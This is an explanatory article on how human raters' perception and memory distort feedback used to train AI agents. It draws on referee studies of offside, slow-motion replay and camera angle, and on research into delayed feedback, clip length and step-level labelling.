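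A follow-up experiment in the same study suggests that experienced officials still see the illusion but compensate for it. International assistant referees were no better than amateur players at telling offside from onside. They were more reluctant to call offside, especially in the hardest cases, and missed more offsides as a result. Gilis and colleagues did find that international assistants were more sensitive than Belgian national assistants when the defender was moving (a d′ of 1.89 against 1.40), but not when the defender stood still. So training may improve perception a little, but much of the benefit of expertise seems to come from a better-placed threshold for calling offside.

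Telling raters to report a fault only when they are sure would likewise change only their threshold for reporting one. Showing them the true position immediately after each practice answer is more likely to improve how accurately they see it. Gilis and colleagues recommend giving officials this kind of feedback with a still frame.

### Which raters this affects

These limits apply to people watching robots, video games or simulated bodies in motion, but not to people reading an agent's log of commands and edited files, because the text stays still and the reader sets the pace.

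Even among raters who watch video, the flash-lag effect should matter only for some questions. Judging which robot walks better seldom depends on a position at one instant. Judging where a foot landed resembles a tennis line call, and the error should be small. Judging whether a gripper had reached the tray when a light turned red resembles an offside call. A gripper moving at 1 m/s would seem about 5 cm further along than it was, so a rater might pass an attempt that was slightly late. If the rater had to judge whether the gripper had entered a forbidden area when an alarm sounded, the same illusion would lead them to report a violation that hadn't happened. Comparing two clips cancels the error only if both robots move at the same speed, because a faster robot seems further ahead of its true position. These predictions are extrapolated from experiments on referees and laboratory volunteers,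 and developers would need to check them on their own raters.

A vote among raters can correct for one who blinks, looks at the wrong arm or misses the second of two quick events, but not for the forward shift, which most people share. The size of the shift varies between people, but its average isn't zero, so averaging their judgements doesn't remove it.

Majority voting can reduce some errors and make others more frequent. Suppose five raters vote independently, each with the error rates of the assistants in the animated offside test. When the attacker is 10 pixels offside, each rater is wrong 11.3% of the time, but the majority is wrong only about 1% of the time. When the players are level, each rater is wrong 60.4% of the time and the majority about 69%, rising to about 86% with 25 raters. A developer who took agreement as a sign of quality could therefore trust wrong labels.

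A developer can check for a shared error by showing raters clips with known answers, in which the object's positions are at equal distances on either side of the boundary. The object should approach the boundary in half of the clips and move away from it in the other half. The errors should switch sides when the direction of motion reverses if the illusion causes them, but stay on the same side if raters are simply too ready or too reluctant to report a fault.

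## Following a sequence and finding the step that went wrong

Perceptual limits explain errors about a single instant, such as where a gripper was when a light changed. But raters also make mistakes when every action is easy to see, because there are so many actions. A rater may know that a run went badly and still blame the wrong step, and training on that judgment then discourages an action that was fine.

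### Feedback that arrives late

The most direct way to rate individual steps is to press a button while the agent acts. By the time the rater has noticed a step, judged it and pressed the button, the agent has done something else, so the training software has to estimate which step each press refers to.

TAMER, a method that Bradley Knox and Peter Stone developed in the late 2000s, became the standard way to do this. The rater presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A model learns to predict these responses from the agent's situation and action, and the agent picks whichever action has the highest predicted approval. To handle the delay, TAMER uses a probability density f, a curve showing how likely each possible delay is. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, define the credit for each past step as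 the integral of f over that step's time window. If a step lasted from time a to time b and the press came at time p, the delay was somewhere between p − b and p − a, so:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = p − b to x = p − a

Suppose an agent takes 10 actions a second, and every delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely. Then f is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, inside that range and zero outside it. A press at 10.0 seconds must be a response to one of the six steps between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. Each step gets 0.1 × 1.67 = 0.167, or a sixth of the credit. If only one of the six actions was bad, the other five get five sixths of the blame.

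TAMER adds up the credit from repeated presses. A second press at 10.3 seconds would cover the period from 9.5 to 10.1 seconds, so the three steps in both windows would each get a third of a press, and six other steps would each get a sixth. This narrows the blame a little, but it also doubles the total, so a rater who presses repeatedly counts for more than one who presses once. Over many presses, the bad action should stand out because the good actions around it vary. An action that always comes just before or after the bad one will keep sharing the blame.

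*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) assumes much longer delays, spread evenly from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which would cover 38 steps at 10 actions a second. It trains the model to predict the rater's full score for each step, rather than a share of it, and gives more weight to the steps that the rater more probably meant. After 15 minutes of this feedback, the agent often beat its own trainers at the Atari game Bowling. Bowling needs only a few decisions per throw, though, so linking scores to steps imprecisely may do less harm there than in other games.

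TAMER has also worked in a busier game, a version of Super Mario. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020), an agent trained by one of the researchers reached 120 points within 12 games, whereas a standard algorithm that learned from the game's score needed about 500 games. In the same project, 561 museum visitors, aged 6 to 72, trained agents for up to 15 minutes each. Earlier TAMER studies had found that people give a lot of feedback at first and very little later. Silence is hard to interpret because it could mean approval, boredom or inattention. When feedback stopped, the Mario agent stopped learning until the trainer gave feedback again.

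Raters' standards also change as they watch. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) deals with this by turning live scores into comparisons between moments close together, so the software never compares a score from the start of a session with one from the end.

### Ignoring the delay

Some methods credit each response to whatever the agent is doing when the response arrives. *DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a small maze. A program played the observer, approving moves that brought the agent closer to the exit and disapproving of the rest. In the version with delays, 30% of its responses came immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late. If the agent stepped towards the exit and then turned away, the approval for the step would often be credited to the turn.

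Adding immediate feedback to the maze's own reward helped the agent learn, but with late feedback it did about as well as an agent with none. Arakawa and colleagues warn that ignoring the delay can make feedback harmful, but in these maze results it only became useless. Their own method wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely. It still benefited from the late feedback, so a rough model of the delay may be good enough.

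Delay is also a problem when the rater takes over the controls instead of pressing a button. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that veers off its path towards a tree. If the supervisor takes over just before the crash, the robot learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. In their simulations, agents learned less from late interventions than from prompt ones. Supervisors sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see whether the agent would recover. They may also step in later as the agent improves and they come to trust it.

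Zhu and colleagues reduce the problem by asking supervisors roughly how much error they were tolerating each time they intervened. A stretch of behaviour that made one supervisor intervene must have been worse than a stretch that an equally tolerant or less tolerant supervisor allowed. A model learns from many such comparisons which actions tend to lead to trouble, including actions well before the intervention. The method reduced crashes in simulated driving.

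### Judging from memory

Raters can avoid the timing problem by waiting until the run ends, but then they rely on memory. Three classic psychology experiments suggest how this could go wrong.

People remember the order of events only approximately. In *Positional Uncertainty in Long-Term Memory* (1991), James Nairne asked volunteers to rate words for pleasantness, in five lists of five, without warning them of a memory test. They later reconstructed the order better than chance, and the words they misplaced tended to be close to their true positions. A rater who misremembers a step's position by one or two places could blame an agent's attempt to fix a mistake instead of the mistake itself.

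People also seem to give too much weight to the end of an experience when they judge the whole. For *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 volunteers hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree but stayed painful. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. A rater might similarly prefer a run with extra clumsy steps because it ended slightly better.

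Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described a doctor who decided to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. People rated the decision more highly when told the patient had survived than when told the patient had died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both cases.

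None of these experiments involved AI agents, so the effects could be larger or smaller when people rate agents' runs. Scrolling back through a run should help a rater get the order of events right, but it doesn't reduce outcome bias, because the rater still knows how the run ended.

### How long a clip should be

Judging a clip partly by how it ends can be reasonable. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected 1,812 choices from 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. These people took into account where the van started and ended up, as well as how good each moment of the clip was. Most reward models assume that people only add up how good each moment is.

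To see why that is sensible, suppose that reaching the destination earns $50 and every other move costs $1. A van five moves away can still make $46. If it drives two squares closer, it spends $2 and can then make $48. If it drives two squares further away, it also spends $2, but can then make only $44. The two clips have the same total reward, but the second van has wasted $4. Knox and colleagues call this loss regret:

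regret = best possible total at the start − (reward during the clip + best possible total from the end)

A model based on regret predicted people's choices better than one based on total reward. Its prediction error was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing.

The shorter the clip, the more the rater has to guess about what comes next. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car speeding towards a brick wall. A clip that stops just before the crash shows less harm than one in which the car scrapes the wall and escapes. They also prove that if clips last a single step and raters judge only the reward within them, no number of labels can reveal how much weight the agent should give to future rewards.

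Longer clips show more of the consequences of an agent's actions, but people can label fewer of them in the same time. Each label is also less specific, because it could refer to any step in the clip. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) describes a rating study that limited clips to 200 steps. The researchers had found 50 steps too short to judge behaviour properly, but expected much longer clips to make a reward model harder to train.

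Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put this trade-off into a formula. Their method estimates how good an agent's behaviour is from comparisons of clips that are L steps long. With probability 1 − δ, the error in that estimate is no larger than:

1/(1 − γ) × √(L × log(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

N is the total number of steps that raters watch. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. When raters judge a clip, they also guess how well the agent will do after it ends, and ν is the largest error in that guess. The first term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer comparisons. Watching 10,000 steps gives 500 comparisons of 10-step clips but only 25 of 200-step clips. The second term shrinks with L because less of the judgement depends on the guess.

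With invented but plausible values (γ = 0.98, δ = 0.05 and ν = 10), on a scale where perfect behaviour scores 50, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Clip length | 10,000 steps watched | 100,000 steps watched |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 11.4 | 9.3 |
| 50 steps | 10.5 | 5.9 |
| 100 steps | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 steps | 13.8 | 4.5 |

Of these lengths, 50 steps works best on the smaller budget and 100 on the larger. Assmus and colleagues found the same pattern with a simulated running robot, where the best clip length rose as they allowed more viewing.

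However, a program supplied the preferences in that experiment, and programs don't get tired or forget how a clip began. The formula also treats a rater's judgement of the 200th step as being as reliable as that of the first, so people would probably do best with clips somewhat shorter than the length it gives.

### Locating the first error

Agents built on language models often work in distinct steps, such as running a search or looking up a customer's order, and people can label each one. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains labels for all 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs. A step scored +1 if it helped, 0 if it was harmless exploration and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a mistake, every later step that depended on it also scored −1, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated.

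Under this rule, a rater who misses the first error can also mislabel the later steps that rely on it. For example, if an agent misreads a search result at step 3 and relies on it until step 10, a rater who overlooks the misreading could get eight labels wrong.

Two trained annotators labelled each run separately and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Their reported kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.767, which implies about 53% agreement by chance alone. They also had official solutions and suggested labels from three language models. When a different group relabelled 100 runs without the models' suggestions, 84.1% of their labels matched the originals. Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mostly made the work easier rather than biasing it, although some of the original agreement may have come from seeing the same hints.

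The figures for locating the first error come from 20 language models acting as judges, not from people. The best model matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps but was right about the first error in only 65.8% of runs, including runs where it correctly found no error. Both the best commercial judge and the best openly available one called too many steps correct. Newer models may well do better. Human raters would probably also score lower on locating the first error than on labelling steps, since one wrong label early in a run is enough to misplace the first error.

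The share of correct steps can also make a poor agent look good. The agent with the lowest success rate, a small Qwen model, had a relatively high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

Carrying errors forward seems to help only when the judge is good. Fan and colleagues had models score the steps of eight attempts at each task and used the scores to pick one attempt. With one of the stronger judges, the chosen attempts succeeded 64.2% of the time when errors were carried forward and 50.9% when each step was scored on its own. With a weaker judge, the rates were 49.1% and 52.8%. A judge that misidentifies the first error also mislabels the steps after it.

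### Scoring steps with hindsight

Some steps make sense only in light of what follows. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, asked six AI models to score agents' actions in a text-based household simulation, first with only the run so far and then with the whole run. In one task, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. One of the judges, a model called JEV, scored how much each action had helped, from 0 to 1:

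| Action | Run so far | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Looking around a second time | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Putting the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Going to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Opening the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |

Without the rest of the run, JEV gave the premature step a high score and the necessary steps low scores. Liu and colleagues then ranked the actions within each of 167 runs by score. Including the whole run changed an action's rank by an average of 3.3 places, in runs of about 17 actions.

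The wording of the question also mattered. When the question was whether each action had helped, JEV scored actions that achieved part of the goal 0.36 higher than actions that changed nothing. When the question was whether the task would succeed, the difference was only 0.05. The second question has the same answer at every step of a finished run, so it is little help in identifying which steps were useful. Agents trained on the "helped" scores solved 82.9% of tasks, compared with 69.3% for agents trained on the "succeed" scores and 72.8% for agents trained on final results alone.

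These judges were all models, and no run had more than 30 actions. People would presumably also need to see the heating before they could tell that the trip to the microwave was useful. But outcome bias could lead them to mark down even the good steps of a failed run. Developers could ask raters what each step contributed before telling them whether the final result passed, though that won't help when the failure is obvious from the run itself.

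### How small error rates add up

Even a careful rater will raise false alarms if there are enough steps to check. Suppose a rater has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step, and that these errors are independent. The rater would flag nothing in 36% of faultless 50-step runs (0.98^50) and wrongly report a fault in the other 64%.

False alarms also make it harder to find the first error. Suppose a rater wrongly flags 2% of correct steps and catches 80% of faults. If the only fault is at step 25, the rater must pass the 24 correct steps before it and then catch the fault. The chance of doing both is 0.98^24 × 0.80 = 49%. If the fault is at step 40, the chance drops to 36%.

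For 90% of sound 50-step runs to have no steps flagged, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.2% per step. A rater with a d′ of 2.12 could reach that rate by using a stricter criterion, but would then catch only about 23% of faults, compared with 80% at a 10% false-alarm rate.

A vote works better, as long as raters make different mistakes. If at least two of three raters must flag the same step, a 2% per-step false-alarm rate falls to about 0.12%, and 94% of sound 50-step runs get no flags. Three raters voting this way also catch about 90% of faults, compared with 80% for one rater, but take three times as much rating time. Raters who notice the same fault may flag steps one or two apart, so the vote would have to count flags on nearby steps as agreement.

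Raters' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A rater who has misunderstood one of the task's rules may wrongly flag several steps in one run and none in the next, so more sound runs would avoid a false flag than calculated.

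## What slowed replay fixes and what it distorts

Raters who can't follow a clip at full speed can slow it down, and experiments with sports officials suggest that this can help raters see what happened. But slow motion can also make the same act look more deliberate or more serious, so it may make raters' judgments of intent and seriousness less accurate.

### A shooting and a tackle

In 2016, the behavioural scientists Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse published the best-known experiments on slowed replay. They showed people surveillance footage, either at normal speed or in slow motion, of a robber shooting a shop worker. The viewers judged whether the robber had acted intentionally or by reflex.

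People who watched the video in slow motion saw more intent. The researchers used the viewers' answers to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), 39 juries would have convicted unanimously after seeing the normal-speed video, and 150 after the slow one.

The effect on each viewer was smaller than that fourfold increase suggests. If jurors vote independently, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 implies that each juror has about a 76% chance of voting to convict (0.763^12 = 0.039), and 150 in 1,000 implies about 85%. A shift of nine percentage points per person became a fourfold difference because all 12 people had to agree. A developer who trains only on labels that every rater agrees on could magnify a small shared bias in the same way.

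People who watched in slow motion felt that the robber had more time to act. Telling them how much time had really passed reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

Showing people both versions also helped only partly. People who saw both were just under twice as likely to convict as those who saw only the normal-speed video, according to Medical Xpress (2016). That ratio presumably refers to unanimous juries, because about three quarters of individual normal-speed viewers would already have convicted. If so, adding the normal-speed video removed roughly half of the slow-motion effect. In Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional*, Caruso says seeing both speeds "helps a little".

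The researchers found the same bias with an illegal helmet-to-helmet tackle in American football. Viewers who saw it in slow motion thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet and had more chance to avoid it.

*Slow motion in films and video clips* describes a case where slow motion instead made violence look less harmful. In slowed footage of white police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, King's own role also looked more active. Slow motion may make movements look more deliberate, which would explain both cases if viewers of the King footage were watching King rather than the officers.

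### Elite referees judging fouls

A football referee who sees a tackle makes a technical decision (whether it was a foul, and how play restarts) and a disciplinary one (no card, a yellow card or a red card). In 2017, Jochim Spitz and colleagues at KU Leuven tested how playback speed affects both. *Perception and decision-making training in Additional Assistant Referees*, on researchportal.be, reports that slow motion made technical decisions more accurate, particularly at corner kicks. At a corner, a referee may have to watch several pairs of players pushing and holding each other at once. Slow motion did not change the accuracy of disciplinary decisions.

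Those clips were staged and included few tackles. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment that used 60 tackles from real international matches. Eighty-eight elite referees from five European countries each judged half of the tackles at normal speed and the other half at quarter speed. Both versions showed the same action, so the clips lasted 3.1 seconds on average at normal speed and 12.3 seconds at quarter speed. The referees saw each tackle once and had 10 seconds to answer.

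Their card decisions matched the reference decision 63% of the time in slow motion and 61% at normal speed. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the data are also compatible with a true gain of about four percentage points.

But the referees were clearly harsher in slow motion. Spitz and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which slow motion had a coefficient of 0.90. This means that it multiplied the odds of a more severe decision by about 2.5 (e^0.90 = 2.46). The model's other coefficients give the chance of a red card for a typical referee and tackle:

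| Reference decision | Red card at normal speed | Red card in slow motion |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow card | 6% | 13% |
| Red card | 41% | 63% |

Slow motion therefore led referees to give more correct red cards and more wrong ones. It looks much more like they became more willing to give red cards than better at telling the two kinds of tackle apart. A developer who checked only percentage accuracy could miss such a change.

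Two former international referees made the reference decisions, and UEFA's chief refereeing officer helped settle disagreements. The two could watch at both speeds, as often as they liked, and they knew what the original referee had decided. If slow motion made them harsher too, some of the red cards counted as correct were too harsh. Spitz and colleagues reply that seeing both speeds reduces the bias, but the shooting experiments suggest that some of it remains.

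### A test with equal viewing time

In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, Mather and Breivik (2020) objected that the earlier evidence about intent in sport came from a single tackle, judged by people with no special expertise. They asked 80 of the 100 officials who run matches in England's top two divisions to judge 60 incidents from foreign leagues. The original referees had treated 20 as ordinary fouls, 20 as yellow-card offences and 20 as red-card offences.

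Every clip lasted six seconds, so a clip at normal speed showed six seconds of action and one at quarter speed showed only the 1.5 seconds around the contact. Before answering, the officials watched two clips of each incident, either both at normal speed, both slowed, or one of each in either order. They rated how heavy the contact was, said whether it was deliberate, and chose a sanction.

Slow motion didn't make the officials see more intent overall. They called 53.8% of contacts deliberate after watching two clips in slow motion and 56.3% after watching two at normal speed, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, slow motion made yellow-card incidents look milder and red-card incidents look more serious.

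Mather and Breivik conclude that slow motion may help officials distinguish moderate offences from severe ones. But it also tended to make ordinary fouls look more serious, which would have made them harder to tell from yellow-card offences. A panel of senior referees later agreed on a sanction for each incident. The officials' decisions matched the panel's 55.4% of the time in slow motion and 55.0% at normal speed, so slow motion didn't make them noticeably more accurate by this standard.

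### Later experiments

In *Slow motion bias*, Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023) asked whether viewers would stop seeing extra intent if they knew how much a clip had been slowed down. Participants rated four basketball fouls, each at normal, half and quarter speed, and some saw a label on the video giving the playback speed. The researchers planned their main analysis in advance for 40 people, then repeated it with all 102 participants.

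Fouls looked more deliberate at quarter speed. In the full group, people who saw the label gave lower ratings of intent at every speed, but slowing the clips raised their ratings as much as it did for people who hadn't seen the label.

This is a problem for the idea that viewers simply miscalculate how long an action took. *Time and video speed perception* sets out the calculation:

original duration = clip duration × playback speed

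A 12-second clip at quarter speed shows three seconds of action, but a viewer who thinks it is running at half speed would infer six. *Neue Veröffentlichung von Tilmann Betsch*, from Universität Erfurt, describes a study of 86 people that also found slow motion makes people worse at judging durations. But if this mistake made viewers see more intent, telling them the speed should have removed the effect. Perhaps they knew how long the action took and still felt that the player had plenty of time.

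In an experiment by Hüttner and colleagues, people were better at identifying the foul at half speed than at normal speed, and quarter speed brought no clear further improvement. Ratings of intent did not rise detectably at half speed. Half speed might therefore give most of the benefit with less of the distortion. The evidence is thin, though. The experiment used only four clips, and all of them contained a foul, so it couldn't show whether slow motion would also lead people to report fouls that weren't there.

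Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Faster, more accurate, more confident*, tested 30 expert and 30 novice referees in China on whether fouls deserved a yellow card. Overall, the referees were more accurate with slower clips. But they had two seconds to answer after a slow clip and half a second after a fast one, so the improvement may have come from the extra time. The referees who set the reference decisions had also judged the fouls in slow motion, which could have favoured the slow condition.

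### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Judges | Material | Kept equal at both speeds | Main effect of slow motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caruso, Burns and Converse | Public | One shooting, one tackle | Action shown | More perceived intent |
| Spitz and colleagues, 2018 | 88 elite referees | 60 tackles | Action shown | Harsher sanctions, similar accuracy |
| Mather and Breivik | 80 elite officials | 60 incidents | Viewing time | No general bias |
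| Hüttner and colleagues | 102 members of the public | Four basketball fouls | Action shown | More perceived intent at quarter speed |

Expertise can't be the whole explanation, since the elite referees in the 2018 experiment also became harsher. The choice of incidents probably matters more. The shooting and the helmet tackle were both serious acts, and the English officials judged the most serious incidents more severely in slow motion. An experiment with one violent clip could therefore find a strong bias that wouldn't apply to milder incidents.

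The disagreement is sharpest over yellow-card tackles, which made up 36 of the 60 clips in the 2018 experiment. The referees in that experiment judged these tackles more harshly in slow motion, whereas the English officials judged them more leniently. One possible reason is that the English officials' slow clips left out most of the run-up, when a player sprinting into a tackle may look reckless. The referees in the 2018 experiment saw the same run-up at both speeds, but had four times as long to look at it in slow motion.

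Playing a clip at quarter speed makes it last four times as long, so an experiment that shows each clip once cannot keep both the action and the viewing time equal. A fairer test would compare one quarter-speed showing with four showings at normal speed. None of these experiments did that, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from slow motion and how much from the extra viewing time.

The experiments also measured different things. The shooting and basketball experiments asked participants about intent, which had no correct answer to check against. The 2018 referees chose sanctions, and a referee can give a harsher one because the contact looks heavier, without seeing more intent. The English study sorted incidents into three groups by the on-field referee's decision, but measured accuracy against the judgement of a panel that could watch every clip at both speeds.

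### Football's rule on slow motion

*Slow motion makes football referees more likely to give a red card* (2017) reports that the International Football Association Board, which writes the laws of the game, had already issued guidelines restricting slow motion in response to the Leuven research. Officials could use it only to decide whether a foul was inside the penalty area or where a tackle had hit the opponent's body.

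The 2019-20 laws, which Mather and Breivik quote, are a little broader. They generally reserve slow motion for facts such as the position of an offence, the point of contact and whether the ball was out of play. Officials should use normal speed to judge the "intensity" of an offence or to decide whether a handball was an offence. So an official can use slow motion to check whether the ball hit a player's arm, but should return to normal speed before deciding whether to punish the player.

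This rule seems a sensible precaution, because slow motion could plausibly distort judgements of severity and hasn't been shown to improve them. Mather and Breivik think football could relax it, since they found no consistent bias. But their slow clips didn't improve agreement with the panel either, and in the 2018 experiment slow motion clearly shifted decisions towards harsher sanctions.

The English officials gave similar sanctions whether they saw the slow clip before or after the normal one, although contact looked heavier to them when the slow clip came first. Because they saw a slow clip in both conditions, the comparison can't show whether officials can disregard a slow replay after seeing it.

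### Getting used to slow motion

Watching slow motion also changes how fast the next clip looks. In *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions* (Mather, Sharman and Parsons, 2017), participants watched footage of people walking or running at about half speed for 30 seconds. They then watched clips of about half a second at various speeds and judged whether the movement was faster or slower than natural.

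Normal speed looked too fast after the slow footage and too slow after fast-forwarded footage. The effect was equally strong when the test clip appeared on the other side of the point participants were staring at, so it wasn't confined to the part of the eye that had seen the slow footage. Each experiment had only five participants, usually including one of the researchers, but the effect appeared repeatedly across experiments.

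After a rater studies a clip in slow motion, movement in a normal-speed video may look faster than it is, by up to 30% according to Mather and Breivik. A robot walking at 1 metre per second could then look as if it were moving at 1.3 metres per second. Slow motion also starts to look normal, so the rater may stop noticing that the video is slowed.

*Caruso, Burns & Converse (2016)* warns that adapting to slow motion could make people see more intent, and recommends keeping slow-motion viewing to a minimum. A later experiment with English officials gives some reason to doubt this. In one part, they watched two six-second slow-motion clips of each of 15 incidents, or three minutes of slow footage in total, but didn't see more intent overall. Adaptation is probably a bigger concern when raters have to judge speed itself.

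Even normal-speed video isn't a neutral standard. Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati (2018), in *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips*, found that people usually underestimated a video's speed. The average error ranged from 2% for footage filmed by a moving camera to 32% for footage of moving objects. Raters who compare two clips of the same task, filmed in the same way, should make about the same error on both, but this is less likely if one clip comes from a camera on the robot and the other from a camera on the wall.

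### Practising at different speeds

Officials can also train at altered playback speeds. In *Faster, slower or real time*, Put, Wagemans and colleagues (2016) trained 96 international-level assistant referees on simulated offside decisions at 75%, 100% and 125% of normal speed. One group moved from slow to fast, another from fast to slow, and a third from normal to slow to fast. Only the fast-to-slow group improved.

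No group practised at normal speed throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that changing the speed works better than ordinary practice. The assistant referees were less accurate on the slow clips than on the normal and fast ones. But Gilis and colleagues had found more offside errors at faster speeds, so slower playback doesn't reliably help even with decisions about position.

Spitz and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Australian footballers practised choosing what to do next in a match. Those who trained with faster-than-normal video improved more than those who trained at normal speed. This training may not suit raters, who have to recognise what somebody else did rather than choose an action in time.

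### What raters should slow down

No published experiment appears to have tested how playback speed affects people's preferences between clips of robots or video games. The best available guidance comes from sport and what is known about perception.

Slow motion should help most when a rater needs to know whether two things touched, which event came first or where an object was. At normal speed, two mistakes 300 milliseconds apart are close enough for the attentional blink to hide the second, but at quarter speed they are 1.2 seconds apart. Slow motion should also reduce the flash-lag effect. If the lag stays the same, a 5 cm error in a gripper's apparent position would shrink to about 1.25 cm at quarter speed.

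Slowing a video down can't recover what the camera missed. In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), people compared videos of a robot arm picking up a can, recorded at 20 frames per second. At that rate, a gripper moving at 1 metre per second travels 5 cm between frames. Quarter-speed playback shows each frame for four times as long, but showing the movement between frames requires rendering more of them in a simulator or filming a real robot with a faster camera.

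Slow motion can mislead raters when speed is part of the task. In *S-EPOA (2024)*, the researchers themselves compared 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, and their instructions for a running robot were to prefer the faster clip. Slowing both clips equally shouldn't change which one is faster. But some of the instructions also required the robot to move at least at walking speed, and a rater who doesn't fully allow for the slow motion could reject a robot that is fast enough.

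It is unknown whether slow motion helps raters judge effort or care. When a rater has to decide whether a robot put a glass down gently, slow motion might reveal a wobble they would otherwise miss, but it also makes the landing look softer. The football experiments give no good reason to expect a more accurate answer. The shooting and basketball experiments suggest that slow motion could make an accident look deliberate, such as when a game character hits a team-mate. Nobody has shown that people make this mistake about AI agents, but they might well make it about a humanoid robot or game character.

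A rating tool could therefore ask about facts and quality separately. Raters would use slow motion to check whether the glass touched the tray, then watch the clip at normal speed before rating how carefully the robot moved. Half speed seems a better default than quarter speed. Developers could test this by showing different raters the same clips at different speeds, using clips with known answers. They should count misses and false alarms separately.

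### More time without slow motion

Replaying a clip at normal speed also gives raters more time, without changing how fast the movement looks. Lyu and colleagues first asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of robot videos. One participant overlooked a minor collision between a can and the table. Participants wanted to jump to particular moments, so the researchers built a tool with buttons that looped events such as collisions, picking up the can and letting it go.

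They then had 42 people each label 105 pairs with either this tool or a conventional one. People using the new tool labelled more consistently and said it helped them notice more details, but they took longer. The tool also changed the order of the pairs, displayed charts of unusual features and reminded people to concentrate, so the loops may not have caused the improvement. Consistent labels can also be wrong, as when a rater misses the same collision twice.

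Pausing a video on a single frame gives raters as much time as they want to judge position, but a still picture shows no movement from which to judge speed or force. Still pictures can also introduce their own biases, as they did for the untrained viewers who leaned towards "not offside".

People who check a software agent's log avoid most of these problems, because they read at their own pace and there is no motion to distort. But the log needs timestamps if timing matters, for example when the agent should have waited for a backup to finish before deleting the original files. A reader may also spend a minute on a step that took the agent a fraction of a second. That could make it seem, wrongly, that the agent had time to reconsider, much as slow motion did with the robber, though this too is untested.

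## What more camera angles add

Slow motion and repeated viewing can't show what the camera didn't capture, such as a gripper hidden behind a robot's arm. A second camera at a different angle can capture it. But in studies of referees and jurors, changing the viewpoint sometimes had no effect on their judgements, and sometimes changed them for reasons that had little to do with the facts.

### Offside from the wrong spot

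An assistant referee who isn't level with the last defender can misjudge offside even when nobody is moving. Oudejans, Verheijen and colleagues (2000) concluded in *Errors in judging ‘offside’ in football* that assistants often stand beyond the last defender, where errors are "optically inevitable".

Suppose an assistant stands 1 metre nearer the goal than the last defender, who is 20 metres away across the pitch. The assistant's line of sight to the defender slants away from the goal by 1 metre over those 20 metres, so 10 metres beyond the defender it has slanted another 50 cm. An attacker there who is 30 cm onside is still on the goal side of the line of sight, and so looks offside. If the attacker is instead 10 metres closer to the assistant than the defender is, the error reverses, and an attacker who is 30 cm offside looks onside. In general:

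apparent shift towards the goal = d × (a/b − 1)

Here d is how far the assistant stands ahead of the defender, and a and b are the distances across the pitch to the attacker and the defender. The shift is 1 × (30/20 − 1) = 0.5 m for the far attacker and 1 × (10/20 − 1) = −0.5 m for the near one. If the assistant stands behind the defender, d is negative and both errors reverse, as Wühr and colleagues explain.

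In the German matches that Hüttermann and colleagues studied, assistants were 0.79 metres off the line on average. That would shift the apparent position of the far attacker in the example by about 40 cm, close to the 35 cm estimated earlier for the flash-lag effect with a fast runner. Both explanations also predict wrong flags when the assistant is too far forward and the attacker is on the far side.

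Later studies count against viewing angle as the main cause. In *Effect of positioning on the accuracy of decision making of association football*, Mallo, Gonzalez Frutos and colleagues (2012) examined 165 close offside situations from the 2009 Confederations Cup. Assistant referees got 12.7% of them wrong. Their distance from the offside line did not affect their accuracy, which was also true at the 2002 and 2006 World Cups.

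However, a total error rate can hide an effect of position, because standing too far forward could add wrong flags while preventing misses. Splitting the errors by type gives a different picture, both for those matches and for the staged test by Gilis and colleagues:

| Where the assistant stood | Wrong flags, staged test | Misses, staged test | Wrong flags, 2009 matches | Misses, 2009 matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
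| Ahead of the line | 55 of 131 (42%) | 15 of 89 (17%) | 5 of 18 (28%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |
| On the line | 181 of 545 (33%) | 31 of 172 (18%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
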